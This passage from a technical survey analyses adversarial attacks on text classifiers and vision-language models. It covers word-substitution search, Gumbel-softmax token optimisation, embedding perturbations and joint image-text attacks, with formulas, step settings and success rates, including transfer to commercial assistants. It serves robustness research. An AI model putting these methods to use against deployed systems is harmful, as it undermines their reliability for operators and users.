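Rounding a perturbed embedding to the nearest token can leave the text unchanged. If the closest other embedding is a distance D away, any perturbation shorter than D/2 rounds back to the original token. The gradient G can still estimate the effect of replacing token a with token b, as G · (e(b) − e(a)), where e gives a token's embedding. But this linear estimate is reliable only over short distances, and replacing a token moves the embedding a long way.

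The size of a change to text is also hard to define. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting "not" is a single edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning. A limit on the number of edits therefore protects meaning much less than a limit on pixel changes does.

Researchers have dealt with these obstacles by searching over whole words, by optimising a score for every possible token, or by perturbing the embeddings instead of the words.

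### Replacing words under a count limit

BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BERT-ATTACK*, uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements. It first looks for the words that matter most to the victim model. It masks each word in turn and measures how far the score of the correct class falls:

$$I_i = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus i})$$

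Here S is the sentence, S∖i is that sentence with word i masked, and o_y is the model's score for the correct class before conversion to a probability. This ranking serves the same purpose as the gradient does for images but requires only the model's outputs.

BERT then reads the original sentence and lists its K most likely words for each position. Li and colleagues leave the sentence unmasked at this stage because, given only "I like the ___", BERT could fill the gap with "dog" as easily as "cat". The attack starts with the most important word and tries its candidates. If one of them changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's score for the correct answer and moves on to the next word. Rare words take more computation because BERT splits them into pieces, and a word in three pieces with ten candidates for each has 1,000 possible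 replacements.

On IMDB film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, or nine to ten words in a review of average length. It used 454 queries per review.

In their attack on image-text models, Zhang and colleagues allow one replaced token and ten candidates. A caption has no class score, so they choose the replacement that moves the caption's embedding furthest:

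$$t' = \arg\max_{t^*}\; \lVert f_T(t^*) - f_T(t)\rVert$$

f_T is the text encoder, and t* ranges over the permitted replacements. A caption of 12 words with ten candidates each has only 120 of them, so an attack can simply try them all. With two replacements allowed, there would be 6,600 more.

This search takes no gradient steps, so it has no gradients for momentum to accumulate. It also doesn't use projection in the geometric sense, because it never exceeds the limit on replaced words. Projection wouldn't be well defined here anyway, because more than one permitted sentence can be closest. For example, if a sentence has two replaced words and the limit is one, undoing either replacement gives a permitted sentence equally close to it.

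Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, tested BERT-Attack on the same four models as the PGD transfer results for images given earlier. These are its R@1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k:

| Surrogate | Tested on ALBEF | Tested on TCL | Tested on CLIP (ViT) | Tested on CLIP (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% | 32.69% |
| TCL | 11.89% | 14.54% | 29.69% | 33.46% |
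| CLIP (ViT) | 9.59% | 11.80% | 28.34% | 30.40% |
| CLIP (CNN) | 8.86% | 12.33% | 27.12% | 30.40% |

The choice of surrogate hardly matters for text, whereas PGD on images succeeded far more often on the surrogate than on any other model. CLIP with the vision transformer fails on 27% to 30% of images whichever model is used to select the words, and the words selected using that same model are not the most damaging. The attack evidently doesn't depend on weaknesses peculiar to one model, so there is little transfer gap for momentum to close.

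A likely reason is that a new word changes the caption's meaning for every model and for people. If "dog" becomes "cat", a good retrieval model should stop matching the caption to a picture of a dog, yet this counts as a successful attack. A baseline that replaced words at random would help show how much the search contributes.

BERT-Attack offers limited protection against such changes. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues filter out antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment classification. Liu and colleagues note that a masked language model may fill the blank in "I ___ you" with either "love" or "hate". They instead take replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A replacement's vector must have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the original word's vector. For words that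 have no counter-fitted vector, they use BERT's suggestions without this safeguard.

### Optimising a score for every token

Guo and colleagues make gradient steps possible by optimising token scores instead of the tokens themselves. Their attack, GBDA, gives every vocabulary token a score at every position in the text. For n positions and V tokens, the scores form an n × V matrix Θ. A higher score gives a token a higher probability at that position, and the attack adjusts the scores until texts drawn from these probabilities fool the model.

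Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so it would block the gradient. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\!\left((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\!\left((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/\tau\right)}$$

The g terms are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. If the attack added them to the scores and picked the highest total, it would draw each token with its intended probability. The formula instead gives every token a share, and lowering the temperature τ brings the shares closer to a single choice. For two tokens with totals of 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.99%.

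The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these shares:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{i,j}\, e(j)$$

This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through it. But it may lie between "dog" and "cat", at a point that no real text produces. The attack therefore has to draw actual tokens at the end, and the resulting text may not fool the model. Guo and colleagues draw repeatedly until one text does or they reach a maximum number of attempts. If each draw has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 succeeds about 88% of the time, so results from repeated draws aren't comparable with results from a single draw. Checking the draws on the victim model also requires queries, though only for the model's final answers.

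*Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same variable in VLP-attack, which perturbs the image and text at the same time. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 13 and every other token starts at 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 90%, so a 30-token text drawn before any optimisation would have about three random replacements.

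The scores have their own optimiser, RMSProp, with a learning rate of 0.3 and momentum of 0.6. The image has a separate update with L1-normalised gradients and a sign step. In PyTorch, which Wang and colleagues use, the RMSProp update for a loss to be minimised is

$$v \leftarrow \rho v + (1-\rho)G^2, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.6\,b + \frac{G}{\sqrt{v}}, \qquad \Theta \leftarrow \Theta - 0.3\,b$$

where G is the gradient with respect to the scores, every operation applies entry by entry, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out. As in MI-FGSM, b is a decaying sum of rescaled gradients. But RMSProp rescales each entry by its own history, while MI-FGSM divides the whole gradient by one norm, and there is no sign function at the end.

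With PyTorch's default ρ of 0.99, the first step changes every score with a nonzero gradient by about 3, regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradients stay the same, the second step changes each of these scores by almost 4. If a candidate's score rises while the original token's falls, the starting gap of 13 can therefore close in two iterations.

Momentum has the same purpose here as with random image crops, because new Gumbel noise makes the gradient vary even when the scores don't change. Guo and colleagues use Adam, which also uses momentum, and average over several draws in each iteration.

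#### Penalties in place of a bound

The scores have no epsilon ball, and nothing clips or projects them. GBDA instead adds two penalties to the loss that it minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(e(\pi), y)\right] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\left(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x,\pi)\right)$$

The first term, ℓ, is low when the model gives a wrong answer. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, so it penalises unlikely sequences of words. R_BERT is BERTScore, which uses contextual embeddings to match each original token to the most similar token in the new text, then takes a weighted average of the similarities.

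VLP-attack uses the same two ideas. For retrieval, it gives its main attack loss a weight of 8 and each penalty a weight of 1. In the printed objective, Wang and colleagues maximise a sum that includes both the negative log-likelihood, which should be small, and the similarity, which should be large. This would reward unnatural text, but their description suggests that the sign is a mistake. The signs in GBDA are safer to implement.

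A penalty discourages changes in meaning but does not cap them. With a weight of 8 on image-text similarity and 1 on BERTScore, and ignoring the other terms, the attack can accept a drop of up to 0.4 in BERTScore to lower the image-text similarity by 0.05. The right weight also depends on the scale of the attack loss. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts GBDA to reasoning segmentation, in which a model outlines the part of an image that a text describes indirectly. It tries similarity weights of 0, 100, 150 and 200.

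In practice VLP-attack changes text only slightly more than BERT-Attack does with its one-word limit. The table shows the share of tokens changed and the similarity between the old and new texts on a scale up to 100, according to Wang and colleagues:

| Attack | Tokens changed, Flickr30k | Similarity, Flickr30k | Tokens changed, MSCOCO | Similarity, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 10.8% | 90.7 | 12.3% | 89.9 |
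| GBDA | 33.4% | 84.6 | 35.6% | 82.5 |
| VLP-attack | 14.6% | 90.3 | 14.3% | 90.1 |

The penalties don't seem to be the main reason. Without the similarity penalty, VLP-attack's similarity on Flickr30k fell only from 90.3 to 88.6, and the share of changed tokens stayed almost the same. Removing the fluency penalty raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, from 61.6 to 62.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that both penalties help, but the effects are small.

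The attack probably stays close to the original text because it starts there and runs for only ten iterations. When Wang and colleagues ran it for longer, they adjusted the learning rate to keep the similarity and the share of changed tokens near their ten-iteration values. The learning rate and the number of iterations thus limited how far the attack moved from the original, much as a bound would.

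### Perturbing the embeddings

An attack that doesn't need to produce words can use projected gradient steps directly. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, do this in Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS), which looks for one image perturbation and one text perturbation that work on any input. The text perturbation is a vector δ added to the prompt's embedding, with an L2 length of at most ε. The attack is targeted, so each iteration moves against the gradient of the loss for the chosen reply:

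$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(\delta_k - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\rVert_2}\right)$$

Projection rescales the perturbation, as it does for images under an L2 bound. If a step takes δ to (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 2, projection multiplies both entries by 2/5 and returns (1.2, 1.6). Clipping each entry to 2, as under an L-infinity bound, would give (2, 2), which has a different direction and lies outside the L2 ball.

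Fang and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and α to 0.005, with 100 iterations, so the steps add up to 0.5. The attack starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. In 512 dimensions, that noise has a length of about 11, so the first projection shrinks it to a random point on the edge of the ball. Reaching every point in the ball from there would require steps adding up to 1, twice the total available. If the final perturbation has the full length of 0.5, it therefore lies within 60 degrees of its random starting direction. The paper also mentions 70,000 queries, and a longer run would not have this restriction.

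#### How momentum would fit in

MMAS has no momentum term. Adding one, as in MI-FGM, the L2 version of the momentum attack, would replace the gradient in both the numerator and the denominator of the update with the running sum of L1-normalised gradients. The step length and the projection would stay the same.

Momentum could be useful in MMAS because the attack estimates its gradients from queries. It adds random noise to the perturbation and treats the resulting change in loss as the slope in the direction of the noise. Fang and colleagues use ten such samples per iteration. In 512 dimensions, an estimate from ten random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. Summing 100 such estimates would raise this to about 0.8 if the true gradient stayed the same. In practice the gradient will change somewhat, so the gain would be smaller, and only an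 experiment could show whether the attack improves.

However, momentum couldn't correct for a poorly chosen noise scale. In the method section, the samples have the same standard deviation as the starting point, 0.5 per coordinate. In 512 dimensions, each sample would then be more than 20 times as long as the bound, and the change in loss over that distance is a poor guide to the slope inside the ball. The implementation notes give a noise variance of 0.01, which would shorten the samples, but only to a length of about 2.3.

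Embedding attacks are also used outside image-text models. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) perturb the image and text embeddings of products in a recommender system. They use FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack under L2 bounds, and describe no momentum either. They assume an attacker with full access to the system because they want to train it to be more robust.

### What an embedding bound guarantees

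An L2 bound keeps the perturbed vector within ε of the original in the model's embedding space. The effect of a given ε depends on the scale of the embeddings. A perturbation of length 0.5 can turn an embedding of length 1 by up to 30 degrees, but it turns an embedding of length 10 by less than 3 degrees. Xian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by setting the bound to 10% of the embedding's length, which allows a turn of at most about 6 degrees. When a perturbation covers several token embeddings, a paper also needs to state whether the bound applies to each token or to the whole sequence, because a bound of ε on each of n tokens allows a total perturbation of length up to ε√n.

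The bound can help show that a model is robust. If no vector in the ball changes the model's answer, then no real text whose embedding lies in the ball can change it either. But finding a vector that changes the answer doesn't show that a text can, because the vector may match no text at all. If a matching text exists, finding it requires another discrete search. The method in *SPARTA* searches for paraphrases in the space of a text autoencoder, a network that turns text into a vector and back again, so each vector it finds can be decoded into words.

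Someone who can only type a prompt cannot submit an embedding. Inserting one takes only a few lines of code on an open model, but that is a white-box attack.

### Is Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy a black-box attack?

Fang and colleagues present MMAS as a black-box attack that uses only queries. Their threat model is unusually strict because the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters, gradients or confidence scores.

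The method as written breaks these rules. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y' \mid f(v',t'))$$

An attacker who sees only the reply can't compute this number, which the gradient estimate needs at two points. The implementation notes describe using a separate sentence encoder to compare the model's replies with the target reply. The attack could do without probabilities if it used that similarity as its loss. But the paper uses the same kind of similarity to evaluate the attack and doesn't state that the similarity replaces the printed loss.

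The text perturbation is a more serious problem. MMAS adds δ to the output of the victim's text encoder, which an ordinary user of an online service can't access. Fang and colleagues don't describe how to turn the result back into words. They also say that the perturbation applies only during training, but that the final attack uses it on every prompt. The attacker needs access to the inside of the model if the final attack uses the perturbation; otherwise, the attack changes only the image.

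Fang and colleagues computed perturbations on LLaVA and tested them on commercial models, where they report success rates of 41.3% on Gemini 2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5. Users of these services submit images and text, not embeddings, so the image perturbations probably caused the successes, unless the attack also converted the perturbed embeddings to text, a step the paper doesn't describe.

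In an ablation on LLaVA, removing the text attack lowered the average similarity between the model's replies and the target from 0.872 to 0.693. This would suggest that embedding changes are powerful for an attacker who can make them. However, in the paper's main results on LLaVA, MMAS beats one baseline by exactly 0.050 and another by exactly 0.080 in all twelve combinations of task and dataset. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts, so these results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

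### How each bound relates to meaning

Replacing "now" with "not" in the caption "The dog is now on the sofa" produces a grammatical caption that contradicts the original. A one-word limit permits the change. Counter-fitted vectors would probably rule it out, because the two words aren't synonyms. The penalties in GBDA and VLP-attack discourage the change but don't forbid it, and a penalty based on BERTScore may be small because every other word still has a close match. An L2 ball contains the new caption's embedding if the encoder places the two captions close together, as it may if it handles negation poorly.

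A limit on the number of replaced words also allows a greater change in meaning when the text is shorter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, IMDB reviews kept a similarity of 0.86 to the originals after nine or ten replacements. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack replaced about one word in the second sentence, which has eight words on average, and similarity fell to 0.40. Part of the difference may come from how the similarity measure treats short texts, but one word in eight clearly carries more of the meaning than ten in 215.

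Visual questions are shorter still, averaging 6.21 words in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, according to Fang and colleagues. Changing "What colour is the cat?" to "What colour is the mat?" replaces one word and may change the correct answer. A model that answers the new question correctly would then count as fooled if it is scored against the old answer. A pixel bound of 8/255 rarely creates this problem, because people still see the same picture. For text, someone has to check that the original answer is still correct after the change.

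## Perturbing image and text together

An attacker who can change both the picture and the caption usually does more damage than one who can change only one of them, but two changes computed separately can undo each other. Zhang and colleagues give an example from visual entailment, where a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. Perturbing the image alone changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". Adding a separately computed word change made the attack fail, which they call a "1+1<1" effect.

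### Why two changes can cancel

For CLIP, the effect follows from the formula for similarity. Let u and v be the image and caption embeddings, both of length 1, and let p and q be the changes an attack makes to them. The new similarity is

$$(u+p)\cdot(v+q) = u\cdot v + p\cdot v + u\cdot q + p\cdot q$$

The attacker wants this number to be low. The last term depends on both changes and is positive when the two embeddings move in similar directions.

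Suppose the embeddings lie in a plane, with the image at 0° and the caption at 20°, so their similarity is 0.94. Turning the image embedding 30° away from the caption widens the angle to 50° and lowers the similarity to 0.64. If a new word then turns the caption embedding 30° in the same direction, the angle and similarity return to their original values. If it turns the caption 30° the other way, the angle grows to 80° and the similarity falls to 0.17. Both turns move the caption equally far from its old position, so a text attack that maximises only that distance scores them equally.

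ALBEF and TCL fuse image and text into one joint embedding, so the image and text changes should move it in similar directions. If each moves the joint embedding by a distance r, and β is the angle between the two moves, the combined distance is 2r cos(β/2). That is about 1.7r at 60° and r at 120°, where the second change adds no distance. At 150°, it is about half of r. Zhang and colleagues found that the angles between separately computed changes ranged from 0° to 180°. With Co-Attack, their coordinated method, most angles in the joint embedding were below 90°, and the angles grew for separate embeddings.

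On average, two separate attacks still beat one in their retrieval experiments. These are white-box R@1 success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k, with a bound of 2/255 and one replaced word:

| Model | Text only | Image only | Both, separately | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 19.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |

The cancellation is clearer in visual entailment. An image-only PGD attack on ALBEF's class scores succeeded 77.3% of the time, and adding a separate text attack lowered that to 70.6%. Co-Attack, which coordinates the two, reached 79.3%. The corresponding rates for TCL were 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4%. Coordination doesn't always help, however. In text retrieval on MSCOCO, Co-Attack scored 58.8% against ALBEF, slightly below the 60.5% for separate attacks.

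### Text first, then image

Co-Attack replaces a word first and then computes the image perturbation with the new caption t′ already in place. The order suits the two kinds of input, because a word search can't make small corrections, whereas the image can adapt to whatever word the search picked. For CLIP, the image step maximises

$$D\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_I(x)\big) + 3\,D\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_T(t')\big)$$

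where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference normally used for probability distributions. The first term moves the image embedding away from where it started, and the second moves it away from the new caption. For ALBEF, the second term instead measures how far the joint embedding has moved from that of the original pair. Any weight from 1 to 5 on this term gave similar results, and removing it made the attack weaker.

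An attack's success also depends on which embedding vectors it targets. ALBEF's encoders produce one vector for each token or image patch, plus a summary vector. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the image and attacked the joint embedding, they succeeded 60.0% of the time by targeting all the vectors and 20.5% by targeting just the summary vector. Word changes worked better against the summary vector, succeeding 13.7% of the time compared with 7.7% against all the vectors.

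The set-level guidance attack (SGA) also begins with the text. It uses several captions and several sizes of each image, so the perturbation has to work against more than one pairing. It then chooses the word change in the caption again, this time against the perturbed image.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, argue that this last stage weakens the attack. They found that the attack generally succeeded more often before this stage than after it, and that the final examples were closer to the originals in the models' feature space (an average distance of 14.82 compared with 17.64). One possible reason is that the final word choice depends on how the surrogate encodes the perturbed image, which the victim may encode differently.

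Their ablation supports the argument less firmly than they suggest. With ALBEF as surrogate and CLIP (ViT) as victim, putting the third stage back into their SGA-based attack lowered text-retrieval success from 74.7% to 64.9%. In the version based on SA-AET, success fell by less than one point, and in the version based on DRA, it rose slightly, from 52.6% to 53.5%. Repeating the text stage clearly hurts SGA, but it may not hurt other attacks.

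### Alternating between image and text

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, assume an attacker who has a public pretrained model and can query a victim that someone has fine-tuned from it. The attack proceeds in stages and stops as soon as the victim's answer changes:

1. It runs 20 PGD steps on the image, lowering the similarity between clean and perturbed features in every block of the surrogate.
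2. If that fails, it tries one-word replacements from BERT-Attack with the clean image.
3. If those fail too, it ranks the replacement texts by similarity to the original and works through them. For each text it tests the current image, updates the image with that text in place, and tests again.

The last stage divides 20 further image steps among the candidate texts. With three candidates, for example, each gets six steps. The steps for each text after the first start from the perturbed image left by the previous text's steps.

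On visual question answering with ViLT, a model that feeds image patches and words into one transformer, the image attack alone succeeded on 65.2% of questions, BERT-Attack alone on 17.2%, and the full method on 78.1%. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts, since trying the two attacks one after the other would already reach about 71% if they succeeded independently. Yin and colleagues also tested every candidate text with a fixed perturbed image. Updating the image for each text did better, so alternating between image and text also contributes to the gain.

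Human judgement gives a figure well below 78%. Yin and colleagues showed crowdworkers 650 original images and questions, each with the answer ViLT gave after the attack. By majority vote, the crowdworkers rated 287 of the answers (44%) "definitely wrong", so many of the changed answers were evidently still acceptable.

### Updating both at once

VLP-attack, the method by Wang and colleagues that optimises a score for every token, computes image and text gradients from the same loss. Its image update combines momentum, a look-ahead and clipping:

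$$\begin{aligned}
x_t^{\text{ahead}} &= T(x_t) + m_t\\
m_{t+1} &= \mu\,m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J\big(x_t^{\text{ahead}},\,e(\pi_t)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x J\big(x_t^{\text{ahead}},\,e(\pi_t)\big)\big\|_1}\\
x_{t+1} &= \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1})\}
\end{aligned}$$

T applies a random change such as a rotation, a shift or a crop. e(π) is the weighted average of token embeddings that stands in for the caption. The attack averages the image gradient over five random changes before each step. It takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each, within a bound of 16 levels. Wang and colleagues list no value of μ for the image.

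The look-ahead shift is too small to matter, as in the L1-normalised versions of NI-FGSM. The printed formula leaves out the step size, which makes the shift larger, but for a 224 by 224 image with pixels from 0 to 1 it still averages at most about 0.015 levels (one level is 1/255) after nine gradients, so the method as printed is effectively MI-FGSM with random transformations.

The image and text updates aren't quite simultaneous. The printed algorithm puts the text update inside the loop over random changes, so it updates the token scores five times for every image step. At the end, the attack draws a single text from the scores.

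#### The contrastive losses

Pushing an image away from its caption leaves open where it should go. VLP-attack adds contrastive losses, which also give it something to move towards:

$$L = \log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here s⁺ is the similarity to an example the attack should move towards, the s⁻ terms are similarities to examples it should move away from, and τ is a temperature. Training normally pulls an image towards its own caption. The attack reverses this, so the s⁻ examples are the original image, the original caption and altered copies of both. The altered captions come from translating the text into another language and back.

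With one original and one unrelated example and τ = 0.1, the fraction is 27% when the original is more similar by 0.1 and 73% when the unrelated example is more similar by the same amount. Raising L therefore changes which of the two is more similar, and retrieval depends on that ordering.

One loss compares the perturbed image with altered copies of the original image and uses random test-set images as the examples to approach. The other loss works across image and text. Its printed formula pairs the perturbed image with image negatives and the perturbed text with text negatives, but the description pairs each with negatives from the other modality, so an implementation should follow the description.

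### How much of the gain comes from momentum

VLP-attack outperformed the image-text attacks available when it appeared. The table gives attack success on text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30k, with CLIP (ViT) as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues measure success as the fall in retrieval performance. SI-NI-FGSM changes only the image.

| Victim | SI-NI-FGSM | Co-Attack | SGA | VLP-attack without contrastive losses | VLP-attack |
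|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 22.9% | 20.9% | 27.9% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| TCL | 23.0% | 15.5% | 30.3% | 14.5% | 32.3% |
| BLIP | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 44.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 6.1% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Without its contrastive losses, VLP-attack still has momentum, random transformations and optimised text, yet it beats SGA only on BLIP. Momentum therefore can't account for VLP-attack's lead by itself. It may still contribute, since Wang and colleagues never removed it, and running the full attack with μ = 0 would show whether it does. The two contrastive losses seem to have much the same effect, because removing either one lowered performance on TCL by 2 or 3 points, while removing both lowered it by 18.

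Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 50 at the same step size also raised text-retrieval success against BLIP-2 from 19.7% to 25.4%. Plain I-FGSM on classifiers transfers worse with more steps, so the random transformations and contrastive losses may be what keeps VLP-attack from overfitting.

Yin and colleagues provide a more direct test of momentum. They replaced PGD with the momentum update inside VLATTACK and left the rest of the method alone:

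| Model and task | Bound | PGD | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, question answering | 16/255 | 78.05% | 78.77% |
| ViLT, reasoning about image pairs | 16/255 | 66.65% | 67.16% |
| UniTAB, question answering | 16/255 | 62.20% | 63.02% |
| UniTAB, locating objects (RefCOCO) | 4/255 | 93.52% | 92.46% |
| UniTAB, locating objects (RefCOCO+) | 4/255 | 93.40% | 93.10% |
| UniTAB, locating objects (RefCOCOg) | 4/255 | 95.61% | 94.34% |

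No difference exceeds 1.3 points. The victim models here are fine-tuned versions of the surrogate, so the attack is close to white-box and there is little transfer gap for momentum to reduce.

In the white-box experiments by Zhang and colleagues, replacing PGD with the momentum-based MI-FGSM in an image-only attack lowered the attack's success rate on Flickr30k text retrieval from 66.1% to 61.2% against ALBEF and from 56.2% to 48.1% against CLIP (ViT).

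Step size may explain when momentum hurts. Zhang and colleagues took steps of 1.25, presumably in pixel levels, under a bound of 2. In the object-location tasks, the step was about 2.6 levels under a bound of 4. Both steps are more than 60% of the bound, so a pixel value reaches the bound in two steps, and momentum can then hold it there after the gradient has reversed. In the tasks where momentum helped, the step was only 16% of the bound. This is a guess, because the tasks and models also differ, but a sweep of step sizes with and without momentum would test it with little compute.

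### Newer attacks

HQA-VLAttack, by Liu and colleagues, starts from the observation that SGA and DRA lower an image's similarity to unmatched captions as well as to its own. A retrieval model ranks captions by their similarity scores, so if every score falls by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

After replacing a word, the attack perturbs the image in two stages. It starts from random noise and makes the image's features differ from the original's in every layer, giving more weight to layers whose summary vector resembles the final one. It then maximises a contrastive loss, summed over several sizes of the image:

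$$-10\sum_{t'\in T_p}\cos\!\big(f_T(t'),f_I(x')\big)+\sum_{t'\in T_n}\cos\!\big(f_T(t'),f_I(x')\big)$$

T_p contains the original and altered captions that match the picture, and T_n contains the altered captions of other pictures in the batch. The factor of 10 keeps the unmatched captions from outweighing the matched ones. With 16 pictures in a batch and about five captions each, there are roughly 10 matched texts and 75 unmatched ones, so the weighted totals are 100 and 75.

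The unmatched captions also belong to the pool that the victim later searches, so the attacker has some advance knowledge of which wrong answers are available. Larger batches made the attack stronger. An attacker who didn't know the pool would have to use other captions, and Liu and colleagues' main results don't show how much that would weaken the attack.

The two-stage attack by Chen and colleagues, 2S-GDA, drops SGA's final text stage and widens the choice of replacement words by adding synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, to BERT's suggestions. It tests these candidates at the three most influential positions and keeps the one replacement that raises the loss most. For the image, it averages over resized copies and over copies cut into blocks, shuffled and rotated.

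*Transform to Transfer* reports the highest published rates here. Its title points to input transformations, but the result tables compare only complete attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of each component. The next table compares the three newer attacks with SGA, using each paper's own SGA results, again for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30k.

| Attack | Bound | ALBEF to TCL | ALBEF to CLIP (ViT) | CLIP (ViT) to ALBEF |
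|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, run by Liu and colleagues | 2/255 | 45.42% | 33.38% | 13.40% |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2/255 | 73.02% | 52.15% | 25.13% |
| SGA, run by Chen and colleagues | 8/255 | 89.67% | 39.14% | 22.73% |
| 2S-GDA | 8/255 | 97.26% | 74.85% | 54.54% |
| SGA, run in *Transform to Transfer* | 8/255 | 87.88% | 36.69% | 22.42% |
| *Transform to Transfer* | 8/255 | 99.89% | 92.27% | 81.02% |

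The two sets of SGA results at 8/255 agree to within 3 points, so the results of the newer attacks at that bound can be roughly compared. HQA-VLAttack uses a bound a quarter as large, so its lower success rates don't show that it is the weaker method.

Perturbations now transfer well between models of different designs, which was rare with earlier attacks. When transferring from ALBEF to CLIP (ViT), *Transform to Transfer* keeps the correct captions out of the top ten for 78.7% of images, so most of its R@1 successes push the correct captions down by more than a few places.

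HQA-VLAttack and 2S-GDA both use plain PGD with ten steps. The tables for *Transform to Transfer* list ten steps of 2/255 but no decay factor, so they don't show whether it uses momentum.

The image transformations appear to matter far more than the update rule. For attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP (ViT), adding only block shuffling and rotation to SGA raised the success rate from 39.1% to 63.7%. This gain is more than two thirds of 2S-GDA's advantage over SGA. Replacing SGA's update with MDCS raised the success rate by about 3 points. As with random crops, averaging over transformed copies may leave momentum little noise to remove.

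### Separate scales and limits

Pixels and text variables have unrelated units, so an attack that updates both needs to normalise each gradient separately. Suppose the image gradient has an L1 norm of 1 in two successive iterations, while the text gradient's norm rises from 1 to 99. Dividing by the combined norm would scale the image gradient by 1/2 in the first iteration and by 1/100 in the second. The older image gradient would then have fifty times the weight of the newer one in the running sum, although both have the same norm.

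A shared norm would also make the result depend on the pixel scale, which changes the size of the image gradient but not of the text gradient.

Images and text need different step sizes. VLP-attack changes pixels by 1.6 levels per step, or about 0.006 on the 0–1 scale, but the scores of its original tokens start 13 points above those of the alternatives. If each step lowered the original token's score by 0.006 and raised an alternative's by the same amount, closing that gap would take about 1,000 steps. The text optimiser therefore takes much larger steps.

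Separate bounds keep a large change in one input from reducing how much the other can change. Under a joint L2 bound of 5, an image change of length 3 and a text-embedding change of length 4 just fit. If the text change grows to 12, projection shrinks the image change from 3 to about 1.2. With separate bounds, the attack projects each change onto its own ball, so the size of one doesn't affect the projection of the other. When the text attack replaces whole words, as Co-Attack does, a joint norm makes no sense.

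### When gradients disagree

The cancellation that Zhang and colleagues describe is between the effects of the two perturbations, not between the raw gradients. An image gradient has one entry for each pixel value and a text gradient has one for each coordinate of the text variables, so an angle between them has no meaning until both are mapped into a common space.

Two gradients can be compared directly when they apply to the same input. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, Huang, Luo and colleagues perturb only the image but use two targets. One is a text that the victim model should produce, and the other is a picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion makes from that text. The picture is the stronger guide, but it contains details that are not in the text, such as a particular breed of dog.

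The simplest way to use both is a weighted sum of the image-target gradient g_I and the text-target gradient g_T:

$$g = a\,g_I + (1-a)\,g_T$$

In a test on BLIP-2, a = 0.7 worked better than either target alone, but the two gradients opposed each other more often in later steps. Their cosine similarity was negative for 15.5% of 200 samples at the first step, 76.5% at step 150 and 83.5% at step 299.

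Huang and colleagues treat this as direct evidence that irrelevant details in the generated picture harm the attack, but the evidence is weaker than that, because such a conflict appears whenever an optimiser approaches the best compromise between two goals. At an interior maximum or minimum of the weighted objective, the sum above is zero, so g_I and g_T must point in exactly opposite directions (unless both are zero). This would happen even if the two targets were equally good. The first step is more informative, and most samples had no conflict at that step.

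Their remedy, TGGR, removes the part of g_I that opposes g_T:

$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{g_I\cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|_2^2}\,g_T \qquad \text{if } g_I\cdot g_T < 0$$

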